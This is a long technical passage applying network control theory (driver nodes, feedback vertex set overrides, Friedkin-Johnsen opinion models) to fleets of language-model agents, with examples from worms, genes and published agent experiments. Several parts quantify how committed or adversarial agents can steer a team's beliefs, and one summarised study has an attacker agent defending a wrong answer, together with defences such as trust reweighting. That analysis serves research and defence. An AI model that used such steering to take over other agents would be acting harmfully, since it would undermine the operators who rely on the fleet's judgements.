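Control theorists find all the available directions by taking brackets of brackets until no new directions appear. If there are as many independent directions as state variables, the network is accessible, which means the states that the controller can reach fill a region of full dimension rather than only a line or surface. In a linear network, the brackets reproduce the columns of Kalman's matrix and add at most one direction, which comes from the network's own motion.

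Accessibility is weaker than full control because the reachable region may lie entirely on one side of the starting state. In the earlier example, the worker's state changes at a rate equal to the square of the planner's state, so it never falls. Liu and Barabási show that such a pair is accessible through a signal to the planner. The two-node network of Sun and colleagues is also accessible, but its reachable region also lies on one side of the starting state.

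Accessibility gives full control if the network stays still whenever the controller does nothing, as a parked car does. Agents usually keep writing to one another without outside signals, so this result doesn't cover most fleets. No general test exists for full control of nonlinear systems, and for some classes of these systems, checking accessibility is easy but checking full control is NP-hard.

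Angulo, Aparicio and Moog (2018), in *Structural accessibility and structural observability of nonlinear networked systems*, worked out what can be inferred about accessibility from the wiring alone. They allow each node any rule built from ratios of functions that have power series. A path from a signal to every node is enough to guarantee that any such rules with that wiring either make the network accessible or will do so after an arbitrarily small change.

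The resulting counts match those of the linear theory when every agent has a different memory. One signal is enough, and it must enter one node in each group that receives no link from outside.

Lin's other condition, the absence of dilations, is no longer necessary because nonlinear nodes can respond differently to the same signal. Suppose a coordinator has state c, and the states of two workers change at the rates c and c³. The controller holds c at 2 for one unit of time and then at −1 for two units. Ignoring the brief switch between them, the first worker's state rises by 2 and falls by 2, ending where it started, while the second's rises by 8 and falls by 2, ending 6 higher. Sun and colleagues use this network as an example of a fully controllable network whose linearisation isn't fully controllable.

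As in the linear theory, the controller can't separate identical nonlinear agents that start in the same state and receive the same messages, unless their rule involves chance. Symmetry doesn't always prevent control, though. Liu and Barabási describe simulations of three-neuron circuits in which control was poorest when all three neurons were interchangeable, but a circuit with only rotational symmetry lost no controllability.

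Angulo and colleagues list other limits. If signals can only be added to what a node receives, as in the linear equation, a dilation made up of nodes that respond only to the signal still prevents accessibility. Restricting the kinds of rule can also make the conditions stricter, as they found for models of ecosystems. And some individual networks break the pattern:

dx1/dt = x2 + x3 · u

dx2/dt = −x1

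dx3/dt = −x1 · u

This wiring is structurally controllable in the linear theory, but x1² + x2² + x3² stays constant whatever the signal. Agents that divide a fixed budget among themselves have a similar constraint, since no message can change the total.

### Four ways in which agents may not be linear

An agent's response may saturate, meaning that stronger messages eventually stop having more effect. Suppose a worker's log-odds follow

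w(t+1) = 0.8 · w(t) + 0.4 · tanh(c(t))

where tanh is a curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Near zero, this matches a linear worker with a link of strength 0.4. But if the worker starts undecided, its state can never pass 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2, which is 88 per cent confidence. The linear version has no such ceiling.

Saturation also makes some tasks that need large signals impossible. In an earlier example, a controller could separate two workers with memory strengths of 0.80 and 0.79 by setting the coordinator's state to 100 and then −79. If each worker takes in tanh(c) instead of c, and both start at zero, their states can never differ by more than 1/0.20 − 1/0.21, or about 0.24. The structural test misses this limit because saturation weakens the links but never reduces their strength to zero. When the coordinator is 95 per cent confident, small changes in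 its state have only 1 per cent of the effect they have when it is undecided.

An agent may also act only when its input passes a threshold. Suppose a reviewer rejects a patch if at least two of three workers object. Except at the threshold, a small change in a worker's confidence does not affect the reviewer's decision, so linearisation removes the link between them. If every agent behaved like this, the linearised graph would have no links, and full control would appear to require a signal to every agent. The theorem of Angulo and colleagues does not cover hard thresholds because it requires smoother rules.

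When agents make discrete choices, the linear result can instead give too low a count of the drivers needed. In a Boolean network, each node is either 0 or 1 and updates by a logical rule. Suppose every member of the team of five votes yes or no, the workers copy the planner, and the planner copies the reviewer. At each step, the controller sets the votes of the first two workers, which form one of the smallest driver sets in the linear theory.

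| Reviewer's rule | States the team can reach after starting with five no votes |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority of the workers | all 32, within four steps |
| Approve only if all three workers approve | 4 of 32 |

Under majority rule, the two controlled workers always outvote the third, so the controller decides what the reviewer passes on. Under unanimity, the other three agents stay at "no" because each waits for another, as in the group-chat example. The wiring is the same in both cases, so any calculation based on wiring alone gives the same result for both.

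A computer can check all 32 states of this team, but the problem quickly becomes intractable as fleets grow. Liu and Barabási report a 2007 proof by Akutsu and colleagues that finding signals that bring a Boolean network to a chosen state is NP-hard in general. An efficient method exists if the network is a tree or has at most one directed cycle, but this team of five has three cycles, one through each worker. A Boolean network can be rewritten exactly as a linear one, but the linear version needs an entry for each of the 2^N joint states, far too many for a large fleet.

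Finally, a language model usually samples its reply at random, so the same message can produce different answers. The controller can then change only the probability of reaching a specified state, whereas full control means reaching it for certain. Suppose the controller can make each agent vote as instructed 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Five agents will all comply in 59 per cent of attempts, but 100 agents will all comply in only about one attempt in 38,000.

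Sampling affects averages much less. In roughly 95 per cent of attempts, between 84 and 96 of those 100 agents will comply. Sampling can also smooth out a threshold. If stronger arguments gradually raise the probability that an agent approves, its average response has a slope even though each vote is yes or no. The linear theory may therefore describe the average behaviour of a large fleet better than the behaviour of any single agent, provided the agents' measured responses are close to linear over the range that matters.

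### Pollinators and yeast genes

Even if the linear count is wrong, the driver nodes might still be useful places to intervene. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, tested this on plant-pollinator networks, with a form of attractor control as the goal. In their equations, weakening the benefits that species give one another eventually makes the whole community collapse, and restoring those benefits alone doesn't bring it back.

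They simulated the collapse, then strengthened the benefits again while holding one pollinator species at a fixed abundance. They repeated this for every pollinator and considered a species more important the earlier the community recovered. For the linear comparison, they generated 1,000 smallest driver sets for each network and counted how often each species appeared. They needed a large sample because one network had about 10^12 such sets.

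The two rankings were negatively correlated in most of the 43 networks. A few networks had small positive correlations, and only one, with just six pollinators, had a large one. Species with many links tended to be the best for recovery, while the smallest driver sets tended to include species with few links.

Jiang and Lai found the same pattern in two parts of a yeast gene network. In the larger part, which had 81 genes and needed 17 drivers, holding any one of four genes at high activity failed to revive the network, even though these genes appeared in more than 80 per cent of the smallest driver sets.

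The word "irrelevance" in the title overstates the evidence. Jiang and Lai compared recovery through one override with full control through many signals, so they changed the goal and the means of intervention as well as the equations. A gene that affects few others may need its own signal for full control because so little else can move it, but it would be a poor choice for reviving the network even if every rule were linear. The result does show that a list of driver nodes is a bad guide for an operator who wants to restore a collapsed fleet. A well-connected agent is probably a better first choice.

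### What the worm experiments show

The best experimental support for the linear theory comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm whose nervous system biologists have mapped almost completely. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Yan, Vértes and colleagues treated the worm's response to touch as a target control problem. The signals enter at the touch receptors, pass through a network of 279 neurons and end at 95 muscles. In the linear model, the receptors can control 89 of the muscles independently. The researchers then deleted each class of neuron from the model and checked whether this number fell.

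In the model, losing any one of 12 neuron classes would reduce control of the muscles or the motor neurons. Earlier work had already linked 11 of these classes to movement, but not the twelfth, a single neuron called PDB. Five motor neurons in the model carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles. Without PDB, only four do, so the worm can independently control four muscles in the group instead of five.

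Yan and colleagues destroyed PDB with a laser and filmed the worms. The share of deep turns made towards the belly fell from 81.9 per cent in the comparison group to 63.8 per cent in worms without PDB. Although the model ignores the strength of every connection, it also correctly predicted differences within a class of six similar neurons, called DD. Destroying DD04 or DD05 changed the movement of the tail, while destroying DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect.

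Yan and colleagues justify using a linear model by noting that if the linearised system is controllable along a path, so is the real one. That guarantee doesn't cover their predictions, which concern losses of control. A nonlinear system may remain controllable when its linear version is not, as Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*, a defence of the method by the same team.

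Angulo and colleagues use their own theorem to make the opposite prediction. Signals can still reach every muscle without PDB, so the worm should still be able to adopt every pose, perhaps by a longer route. The published turning data don't settle which prediction is right, because worms without PDB made belly turns less often but still made them. The nervous system may have lost some independent control, or some movements may have become harder but still possible.

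The predictions also depend on what the model assumes about memory, which it represents with self-loops. Yan and colleagues gave all neurons one kind of self-loop and all muscles another. Towlson and colleagues call different self-loops for every cell the most realistic case, but had not explored it. Cowan and colleagues' argument implies that every muscle would then be controllable as long as a signal could reach it. Every muscle can still be reached from the touch receptors after any single neuron class is deleted, so the model would no longer predict any effect from losing PDB. Cowan and colleagues' second proof needs only a path from the signal to every node, which answers Towlson and colleagues' objection that the one-signal result requires the signal to enter every node directly.

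Jiang and Lai calculate that full control of the worm's network takes 101 drivers, although the worm has only 86 sensory neurons. Muscle cells also appear in the smallest driver sets almost twice as often as neurons do, which makes little biological sense because neurons send signals to muscles and not the reverse. These are good reasons not to treat the worm as a system built for full control, but they are weak objections to the work of Yan and colleagues, who fixed the inputs at the touch receptors and asked only about control of the muscles.

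Towlson and colleagues defend the linear model with two main arguments. Recordings suggest that the worm's neural activity moves between a few attractors, so a linear model may be adequate within each one. They also regard the successful experiments as the real proof that the method is useful. But they suspect that the original model overstated control by treating electrical junctions, which tend to make neighbouring cells more alike, as ordinary two-way links. Without these junctions, the model kept its original predictions and added several more. It still leaves out chemical signals that travel outside the wiring. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a later study of the worm's circuits, describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

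Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, used the linear model to check all 38,781 pairs of neurons. For 57 pairs, they predicted that losing either neuron alone would not affect control of the muscles, but losing both would reduce it. Most of the neurons in these pairs are motor neurons on the worm's belly side. Experiments on these pairs could test the model further.

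A similar experiment would be much easier with AI agents, because an operator can remove two agents from a copy of the fleet and run it many times. To test control and not just performance, the operator would have to vary the signals and measure how many outputs still respond independently. If some pairs of agents reduced that number only when both were missing, and the linear model had predicted which pairs, the model would be useful for that fleet even though the agents aren't linear.

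## Overriding the agents that break every feedback loop

Wiring alone still gives a strong guarantee for many nonlinear networks if the goal is attractor control rather than full control and the controller can override agents, not just send them signals.

### The theorem

A feedback vertex set is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no directed cycle. In the team of five, every cycle runs from the planner through a worker to the reviewer and back. Either the planner or the reviewer alone is therefore a feedback vertex set. A single worker is not, because removing it leaves the cycles through the other two.

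Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics and control at feedback vertex sets. I*, proved the main result for networks of the form

dx_i/dt = F_i(t, x_i, inputs to i)

The functions F_i can be almost any smooth update rules that meet two conditions, boundedness and decay. Boundedness means that all states eventually stay within fixed limits. Decay means that, for the same inputs, raising x_i always lowers its rate of change. If the controller makes every node in a feedback vertex set follow its trajectory on a chosen attractor, the rest of the network converges to that attractor.

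The team of five shows why. Once the controller overrides the planner, the reviewer can no longer affect it, and the remaining links form no cycle. Imagine two runs in which the planner behaves identically but worker 1 starts with different opinions. The worker receives the same input in both runs, so by the decay condition the gap between its two states shrinks:

gap(t) ≤ gap(0) · e^(−a·t)

Here a is the slowest rate at which the worker's own state pulls it back. If a is 0.5, less than 1 per cent of the gap remains after 9.3 units of time. The other workers' gaps shrink in the same way. The reviewer then receives nearly the same input in both runs, so its gap closes too. *Theoretical approaches for the dynamics of complex biological systems* (2016) describes this as repeating one argument downward through the network, which works whenever no cycles remain.

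All runs with the same override therefore end in the same way. The target attractor is one of these runs, because the override makes the planner do exactly what it does in that attractor. Every other run must therefore converge to it.

The set is also necessary if the override has to work for every rule that meets the conditions. Suppose the controller leaves two agents free that write to each other and follow

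dx/dt = −x + 2 · tanh(y)

dy/dt = −y + 2 · tanh(x)

The pair can settle with both states at about 1.92 or both at −1.92. If the states are log-odds, these values correspond to 87 and 13 per cent confidence. If the other agents influence the pair only weakly, overriding them can't move the pair from one settled state to the other. A similar example can be constructed for any cycle the controller leaves intact.

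The original theorem assumes that each node that receives no links settles into a single state by itself, so the controller doesn't need to fix those nodes. Zañudo and colleagues extended the theorem to cases where such nodes can have different settings, as an agent that reads a customer's brief would. The controller must then fix these nodes too, because their settings can determine which attractors exist. In the Moltbook graph with links from authors to commenters, this requirement alone would add about 5,000 agents.

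### One planner instead of two workers

The table compares the resulting counts with those for full control in the linear theory. The override counts hold for agents with memory, provided the memory fades.

| Fleet | Drivers for full control, linear and without memory | Overrides for attractor control |
|---|---|---|
| Team of five | 2 (any two workers) | 1 (the planner or the reviewer) |
| Coordinator and 100 workers, writing both ways | 99 (workers) | 1 (the coordinator) |
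| 101 agents that all write to one another | 1 (any agent) | 100 (all but one) |
| Coordinator that only gives orders to 100 workers | 100 | 1 (the coordinator) |
| 100 workers that only report to a coordinator | 100 (the workers) | 100 (the workers) |

In the linear theory, branches raise the number of drivers needed, while loops usually need no drivers of their own. With overrides, branches require no extra overrides because the workers only have to take their states in the attractor, but the controller must override at least one agent in every loop. If 101 agents all write to one another, any two that the controller leaves free form a loop, so it must override 100 of them.

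Adding links can therefore never raise the linear driver count, but it can raise the number of overrides by creating new loops. It can lower that number only by giving an incoming link to an agent that had none.

In the yes-or-no version of the team of five, controlling two workers left the other three agents stuck at "no" when the reviewer required unanimity. Overriding the planner with "yes" instead brings the workers to "yes" after one round and the reviewer after two. This override works equally well if the reviewer follows the majority.

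This team has four attractors: everyone votes yes, everyone votes no, and two cycles of mixed votes that repeat indefinitely. To start one of these cycles, the controller makes the planner repeat yes, no, no. The four attractors contain only 8 of the 32 possible combinations of votes, and the workers always agree in them. Overriding the planner alone can steer the team into any of the four, but it can't make one worker permanently disagree with the others.

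Overrides also avoid the very large signals that full control can require, because the controller only uses states that the agents already have on the attractor. In the chain of averaging agents, holding the first agent at 1 eventually brought the rest close to 1, which is a simple case of this theorem.

### Finding the smallest set

A program can quickly find a smallest driver set, but finding a smallest feedback vertex set is NP-hard. Liu and Barabási warn that a feedback vertex set may be far larger than the smallest one even if no node can be dropped from it. In the coordinator's fleet, the 100 workers form such a set, because leaving out any one of them would restore a loop with the coordinator. Overriding the coordinator alone would also break every loop.

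For small teams, a computer can check every possible set of agents. For larger fleets, the search can first discard agents that receive no links or send none, and repeat this until every remaining agent does both. The discarded agents lie on no loop, although the controller may still have to override those that receive no links. Approximate algorithms can then search the remaining agents. Zañudo and colleagues ran two such algorithms on almost all of their 37 real networks, and the two usually found sets of nearly the same size. In the worm's nervous system, where the difference was among the larger ones, the sets contained 28 and 27 per cent of the neurons.

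Any feedback vertex set works, so an operator who doesn't find the smallest one will only override more agents than necessary. To see how far the set could shrink at most, the operator can count loops that share no agents, since each needs its own override. Ten separate copies of the team of five, for example, need at least ten overrides.

### Why gene networks and companies trade places

Across those 37 networks, the two methods often gave opposite results, as these six examples show.

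| Network | Drivers, share of nodes | Overrides, share of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast genes (4,441 nodes) | 96.5% | 0.9% |
| *E. coli* genes (418 nodes) | 75.1% | 18.2% |
| Votes among Wikipedia users | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Trust among Epinions users | 54.9% | 36.4% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 20.4% | 46.8% |
| Manufacturing company (77 people) | 1.3% | 87.0% |

The difference comes mostly from loops. In the larger yeast network, only 1.4 per cent of the genes belong to a group whose members can all affect one another, and nearly all the others are downstream. In the manufacturing company, 76 of the 77 people belong to such a group, and attractor control takes 67 overrides.

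The number of links each node has poorly predicts how many nodes need overriding. When Zañudo and colleagues shuffled the phone network but kept each node's number of links, the share of nodes needing an override fell from 47 to 18 per cent. The real network had 34,973 pairs with links in both directions, while the shuffled versions had about nine. When the shuffling also preserved loops of up to four links, the number of overrides matched the real one in most networks. An operator therefore needs to know which agents reply to one another, because at least one agent in every such pair must be overridden.

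The most extreme reversal, on Slashdot, is probably misleading. Its trust network needs 4.5 per cent of users as drivers and 99.8 per cent as overrides. These figures would be expected if almost every user who receives a link also has a self-loop in the data. Self-loops complete the matching, leaving only users who receive no links as drivers, and each self-loop forces its own node into the override set. Shuffling left only about 92 self-loops among 82,168 users, and the override share fell to 33 per cent.

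Zañudo and colleagues argue that the override counts fit experiments in which biologists reprogrammed cells with only a few interventions. That supports attractor control as the relevant goal in biology, but it doesn't show that either method is better for fleets in general. An operator who needs each worker to hold a separately chosen opinion still needs full control.

### When fewer overrides are enough

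Guaranteeing control under every rule the agents might follow can take far more overrides than controlling one particular fleet. If 101 agents all average what they read, holding one at a fixed position brings the others to it, although the theorem requires 100 overrides. When the theorem's conditions hold, its override count is therefore an upper limit on the number a particular fleet needs.

Sometimes the right agents to override also depend on the target. If the reviewer in the voting team requires unanimity, overriding one worker with "no" brings everyone to "no" within three rounds. Overriding the same worker with "yes" can't bring the team to "yes", because the reviewer also needs a "yes" from the other workers.

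Zañudo and colleagues tested smaller sets on two models of the genes that divide a fruit fly embryo into segments. In one model, 16 of the 52 nodes in the full set were enough to produce the normal pattern, and in the other, 12 of 14 were. *Structure-based approach to identifying small sets of driver nodes in biological networks* (2021) gives an example where overriding one node can bring a model to either of its two attractors.

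Newby, Zañudo and Albert (2023), in *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks*, examined how to choose such a subset from the wiring. They generated nine networks of 30 to 50 nodes with link patterns like those of gene networks, and gave each 100 different sets of rules. The feedback vertex sets had 5 to 9 nodes. They ranked subsets of these by how widely an influence starting in each subset would spread.

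A choice of nodes counted as successful if it scored above 0.9 on a measure of steering the network towards an attractor or away from one. In every network, at least one of the five top-ranked single nodes succeeded under at least 90 per cent of the rule sets. Almost all the top-ranked groups of three did too.

These results may not carry over to agents, because the rules came from a class common in biology, in which some inputs can settle the outcome by themselves. A reviewer that rejects a patch because one worker objects follows this kind of rule. Majority voting among three agents does not, since no single vote settles the result.

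Being able to steer a network to every one of its attractors is also harder than steering it to just one. *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks* (2020) found that the sets of nodes particular networks needed to cover all their attractors were about as large as the networks' feedback vertex sets. On average, 88 per cent of the nodes in those sets also belonged to a feedback vertex set. An intruder who wants one outcome may therefore need fewer agents than an operator who wants to be able to choose any of the possible outcomes.

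### Where counts from wiring go wrong

Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested predictions based on wiring in Boolean networks small enough for a computer to check every state. Their controller could flip a driver's value at any moment, and then the network's own rules took over again. They compared the results with the linear matching method and with minimum dominating sets, a method that assumes a driver can influence all its neighbours at once but nothing beyond them.

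In one network of three nodes, the first affects the other two, and the second affects the third. Both methods predict that the first node is enough for full control. Gates and Rocha checked all 64 possible combinations of rules, and the prediction held for only 8. Even among the 20 combinations of ordinary rules in which every link mattered, it held for only 4.

They also studied a ring of three nodes with self-loops, for which the linear theory requires only one driver. Of the 2,228 sets of rules that produced more than one attractor, 65 per cent didn't allow a single driver to move the network between all its attractors, and 36 per cent didn't allow two drivers to do so. The feedback vertex set theorem would require controlling all three nodes, because each has a self-loop.

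In a larger fruit fly model, the same count was too high for one goal and too low for another. The linear method identified four drivers among 17 genes and proteins. Three of those four were enough to move between all the attractors, but even the method's best set of four could reach only 7 per cent of all states on average. Some sets it didn't identify reached up to 12 per cent. The dominating sets had seven nodes and reached at most 31 per cent.

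In a 12-node model of the yeast cell cycle, the linear method chose one driver. With that driver, the model could reach about 19 per cent of the other attractors on average. Moving between all of the attractors required four drivers.

Gates and Rocha conclude that control methods need to combine wiring with dynamics. Their tests undermine predictions from wiring alone of exactly how many nodes must be controlled, but don't contradict the override theorem. If its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the set of overridden nodes is sufficient, and the set may include more nodes than necessary.

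### Do agents meet the conditions?

The decay condition is the most doubtful for agents. Kondo, in *An Extension of the Fiedler-Mochizuki Theory for Regulatory Networks of ODEs*, gives a simple example of a node that violates it:

dz/dt = z − z³

Left alone, z moves away from 0 and settles at 1 or −1, depending on where it started. An agent would behave like this if rereading its own tentative opinion made it more convinced. This memory counts as a loop, so the agent must be in the override set. z reinforces itself only between about −0.58 and 0.58, but that still violates the condition, which must hold in every state the network can keep visiting.

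If every agent reinforces itself in this way, the controller must override all of them. The count rises from 1 to 5 for the team of five, and to 101 for both the coordinator's fleet and the fully linked one. In the linear theory, by contrast, giving every agent a different memory lowers the count to 1.

Ordinary fading memory doesn't cause this problem. If an agent keeps 80 per cent of its state each round, the difference between two copies that receive the same messages shrinks by a fifth every round. An operator could test an agent's memory by starting two copies with opposite opinions and sending both the same messages. If their opinions don't converge, the memory counts as a loop.

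The same test shows how to adapt the theorem to agents that update in rounds. The proof still works if each agent's gap shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per round and small changes in its input have limited effects. For agents that choose between yes and no, the theorem guarantees success when the overridden agents hold constant positions on the target attractor. Zañudo and colleagues leave open whether overriding them always works when their positions keep switching. It does in the voting team, where all agents update together and have no memory.

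Kondo proves that messages between nodes can arrive late, within some limit, without changing the feedback vertex set. But a node that corrects itself using an old record of its own state may overshoot repeatedly. Kondo's test treats this delayed self-correction as harmless if its strength multiplied by the delay is below 1.5. With a strength of 1, a delay of 1 passes, but a delay of π/2 (about 1.57) fails, and the node can oscillate forever. An agent that corrects its work from an outdated log could have the same problem.

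Boundedness is easier to satisfy, because the same saturation that made some tasks impossible in the linear theory stops agents from driving one another's confidence up without limit. Random sampling is a more serious problem, since the theorem assumes that the same state and input always produce the same response. With sampling, the controller can at best set the probability of each outcome.

The override must also hold regardless of what the other agents say. Telling the planner to support a patch is not enough if the reviewer can persuade it to change its position. The operator would have to replace the planner's messages or run a script in its place. A script that always sends the same message turns the planner into a committed agent. Zañudo and colleagues say the theorem does not predict what happens when an override only comes close to the required state.

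### Knowing where the fleet can settle

The controller must also know how the overridden agents behave on the target attractor. Liu and Barabási describe a model of the daily rhythm in mice with 21 variables, seven of which form a feedback vertex set. The model has two stable rhythms. To switch from one to the other, researchers computed how the seven variables behave in the second rhythm, then forced them to behave that way. The other 14 variables soon settled into the second rhythm too.

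The same method also brought the model to an unstable rhythm and an unstable resting state. A controller can release the overridden nodes once a network is close enough to a stable attractor, but it has to keep overriding them to hold the network in an unstable rhythm or resting state.

An operator doesn't need equations for this. If the fleet has reached the desired agreement before, the operator can record what the planner did in that state and replay it. But if the fleet has never settled on that agreement, the operator has nothing to replay, and the agreement may not be an attractor.

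Counting the attractors can also reveal mistakes in the graph. *Theoretical approaches for the dynamics of complex biological systems* applies the theorem to the genes that control development in a sea squirt. In the published network, a single gene formed a feedback vertex set, yet the embryo had 13 distinct patterns of gene activity. A gene that is only on or off can't account for 13 patterns, so either its exact level matters or the network is missing links.

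The same check works for the voting team. If the planner is the only agent in the feedback vertex set and can vote only yes or no, the team can have at most two resting states. An operator who sees a third should look for a channel missing from the graph or an agent that reinforces its own opinion.

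## How language-model agents actually update on one another

Driver counts for full control assume that an agent's next state is a fixed weighted sum of its own state and the inputs it receives. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well such rules describe language-model agents by recording the agents' opinions before and after they read one another's messages. Most of these experiments measure where a group's average opinion ends up, and steering that average is a more modest goal than full control. But the measured rules also help show whether driver counts apply to real agents.

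### Two linear models of opinion

The simplest candidate is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, usually including its own:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t)

The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent can affect every other and at least one gives some weight to its own opinion, they all end up agreeing on a weighted average of their starting opinions, in which more influential agents count for more.

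The Friedkin-Johnsen model of 1990 adds stubbornness, g, which is the weight an agent keeps giving to its starting opinion:

x_i(t+1) = g · x_i(0) + (1 − g) · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t)

Suppose an agent started at 0.2, the agents it reads now average 0.8, and g, the weight it gives its starting opinion, is 0.25. Its next opinion is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. With g = 0 this is the DeGroot model, and with g = 1 the agent is committed and keeps its starting opinion. When g is between 0 and 1, agents usually settle without fully agreeing.

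Stubbornness doesn't change the number of drivers needed for full control, because a starting opinion is a constant. Let x* be the state where the fleet settles without outside signals, and let y be the difference between the fleet's present state and x*. The constants cancel, which leaves

y(t+1) = A y(t) + B u(t)

Here A is the matrix of weights multiplied by 1 − g. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the rank of Kalman's matrix K, so the driver count is the same as in the DeGroot model. Any other constant in the update rule also leaves the count unchanged, for the same reason.

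### How far a few committed agents move the rest

The Friedkin-Johnsen model also predicts how far committed agents can shift the average opinion of the others. Suppose k of N agents are committed to opinion 1, the rest start at 0, and each of the rest gives equal weight to all the other agents. By symmetry, the uncommitted agents all hold the same opinion x. Each of them reads k agents at 1 and N − 1 − k agents at x, so when the fleet settles

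x = (1 − g) · [k + (N − 1 − k) · x] / (N − 1)

Solving for x gives

x = k(1 − g) / (g(N − 1) + k(1 − g))

With N = 100 and g = 0.1, one committed agent moves the others about 8 per cent of the way to its position, and 11 move them halfway. Fully controlling the same fleet would take 99 drivers because the weights are all equal.

If g is 0, one committed agent eventually brings the other agents to its position, as in the earlier chain of averaging agents. With 100 agents, however, the gap shrinks by only 1/99 each round, so the others need 69 rounds to move halfway to that position.

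Memory makes stubborn agents harder to move. Suppose each agent gives 10 per cent of its weight to its starting opinion, 45 per cent to its current opinion and 45 per cent to the other agents' opinions. The formula still works, but g rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and it takes 22 committed agents to move the others halfway.

Each committed agent adds less than the one before, so under this formula the fleet never tips suddenly.

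### A close fit in small teams

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence that agents follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The researchers ran teams of four, six or eight agents, one of them an attacker that defended a wrong answer. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, either all with one another or through a central agent. In every round, each agent stated a probability for each answer. The researchers afterwards fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen equation to these probabilities, without ever having shown it to the agents.

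Across six language models and two sets of questions, the fitted model accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' beliefs. When the researchers fitted it only to the discussion up to round 7, its predictions accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. Updating the fit after each new round improved the predictions, so the weights probably change somewhat during a discussion.

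Abedini and colleagues derive three ways to make a team harder to take over: adding agents, making them more stubborn, and reducing their trust in the suspect agent. The table shows how much each helps in a fully linked team of six with one committed agent and g = 0.2.

| Team | How far the others move towards the committed agent |
|---|---|
| Six agents, equal trust | 44% |
| Twelve agents, equal trust | 27% |
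| Six agents, stubbornness doubled to 0.4 | 23% |
| Six agents, trust in the committed agent halved | 29% |

Extra agents cost money, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree even without an attack. Abedini and colleagues therefore favour adjusting trust. In their experiments, the system's owner periodically sets questions with known answers and gives more weight to agents that do well on them.

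An operator can also build agents to follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) store each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The language model turns the belief into a comment, a second step turns each comment back into a number, and a fixed formula updates the listener's belief. In groups of 20 fully linked agents, the Friedkin-Johnsen model's predictions accounted for 93 to 99 per cent of the variation in final beliefs. When the researchers raised the share of committed agents from 5 to 40 per cent, the other agents' average belief rose smoothly, as the formula predicts.

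Even these agents didn't always settle where the DeGroot model predicts. When none was stubborn, they should have agreed on a value near their starting average of 0.50. Groups running GPT-5.4 did, but groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at 0.15 and groups running Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Every group used the same belief formula, so the difference came from small distortions that accumulated as the models wrote and read comments over the discussion.

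### A pull towards the model's own opinion

The same problem appears on a larger scale when agents update their opinions themselves. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and another model scored each message from 0 (against) to 1 (for). The agents usually came close to agreement, but not on the opinion that the DeGroot model predicts. Its predictions were typically off by 0.32. It correctly predicted whether an agent would end up for, neutral or against 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

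The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it.

The DeGroot model did correctly predict how fast the agents came to agree. Disagreement should halve every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights, and the experiments closely matched this. A small constant pull towards the language model's own opinion would explain both results. If the pull were 3 per cent per round, only 9 per cent of the starting average would remain after 80 rounds. But with λ₂ = 0.8, the halving time would change only from 3.1 rounds to 2.7.

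Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured such a pull directly. They simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted a rule with four main parts:

next opinion = s · own current opinion + n · neighbours' average + g · starting opinion + p · b

Here b is an opinion that all the agents share, p is the strength of the pull towards it, and the four weights add up to 1. Including the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. The reduction was largest for Llama 3.1 and smallest for Qwen3. The error rose slightly in one of the nine combinations of model and topic, Gemma 3 on climate change.

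Starting opinions had almost no lasting influence, since their weight, g, never exceeded 0.04. The pull towards the shared opinion, p, was much stronger, at 0.17 to 0.37, and the weight on neighbours ranged from 0.004 to 0.17. On several topics, a rule that ignored the neighbours best predicted the average.

The shared opinion b is a constant, so it cancels from the equation for y just as starting opinions do. It changes where the fleet settles but not the number of drivers needed for full control. It also makes the fleet harder to move, because it acts like stubbornness in the formula for committed agents. Under this rule, (g + p)/(1 − s) replaces g in that formula, which then gives how far the others move from their usual resting opinion. The table applies Probine and colleagues' fitted weights to a fully linked fleet of 100 agents, 11 of them committed. With g = 0.1, the same 11 would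 have moved the others halfway.

| Model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.8% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 2.1% | 8.0% |

These figures are extrapolated from smaller and sparser networks. They also don't account for agents' tendency, found in most of the fits, to give more weight to like-minded neighbours. This tendency would further weaken the influence of committed agents with extreme opinions.

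Probine and colleagues also tried giving every agent and every link its own weight, instead of using one set of weights for all the agents. This improved the fit to the data they had used, but made little or no difference to predictions of new discussions. Copies of one model therefore seem to have nearly equal memories and nearly equal links, so a coordinator with 100 identical workers realistically needs 99 drivers rather than one.

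### Weights that depend on what an agent reads

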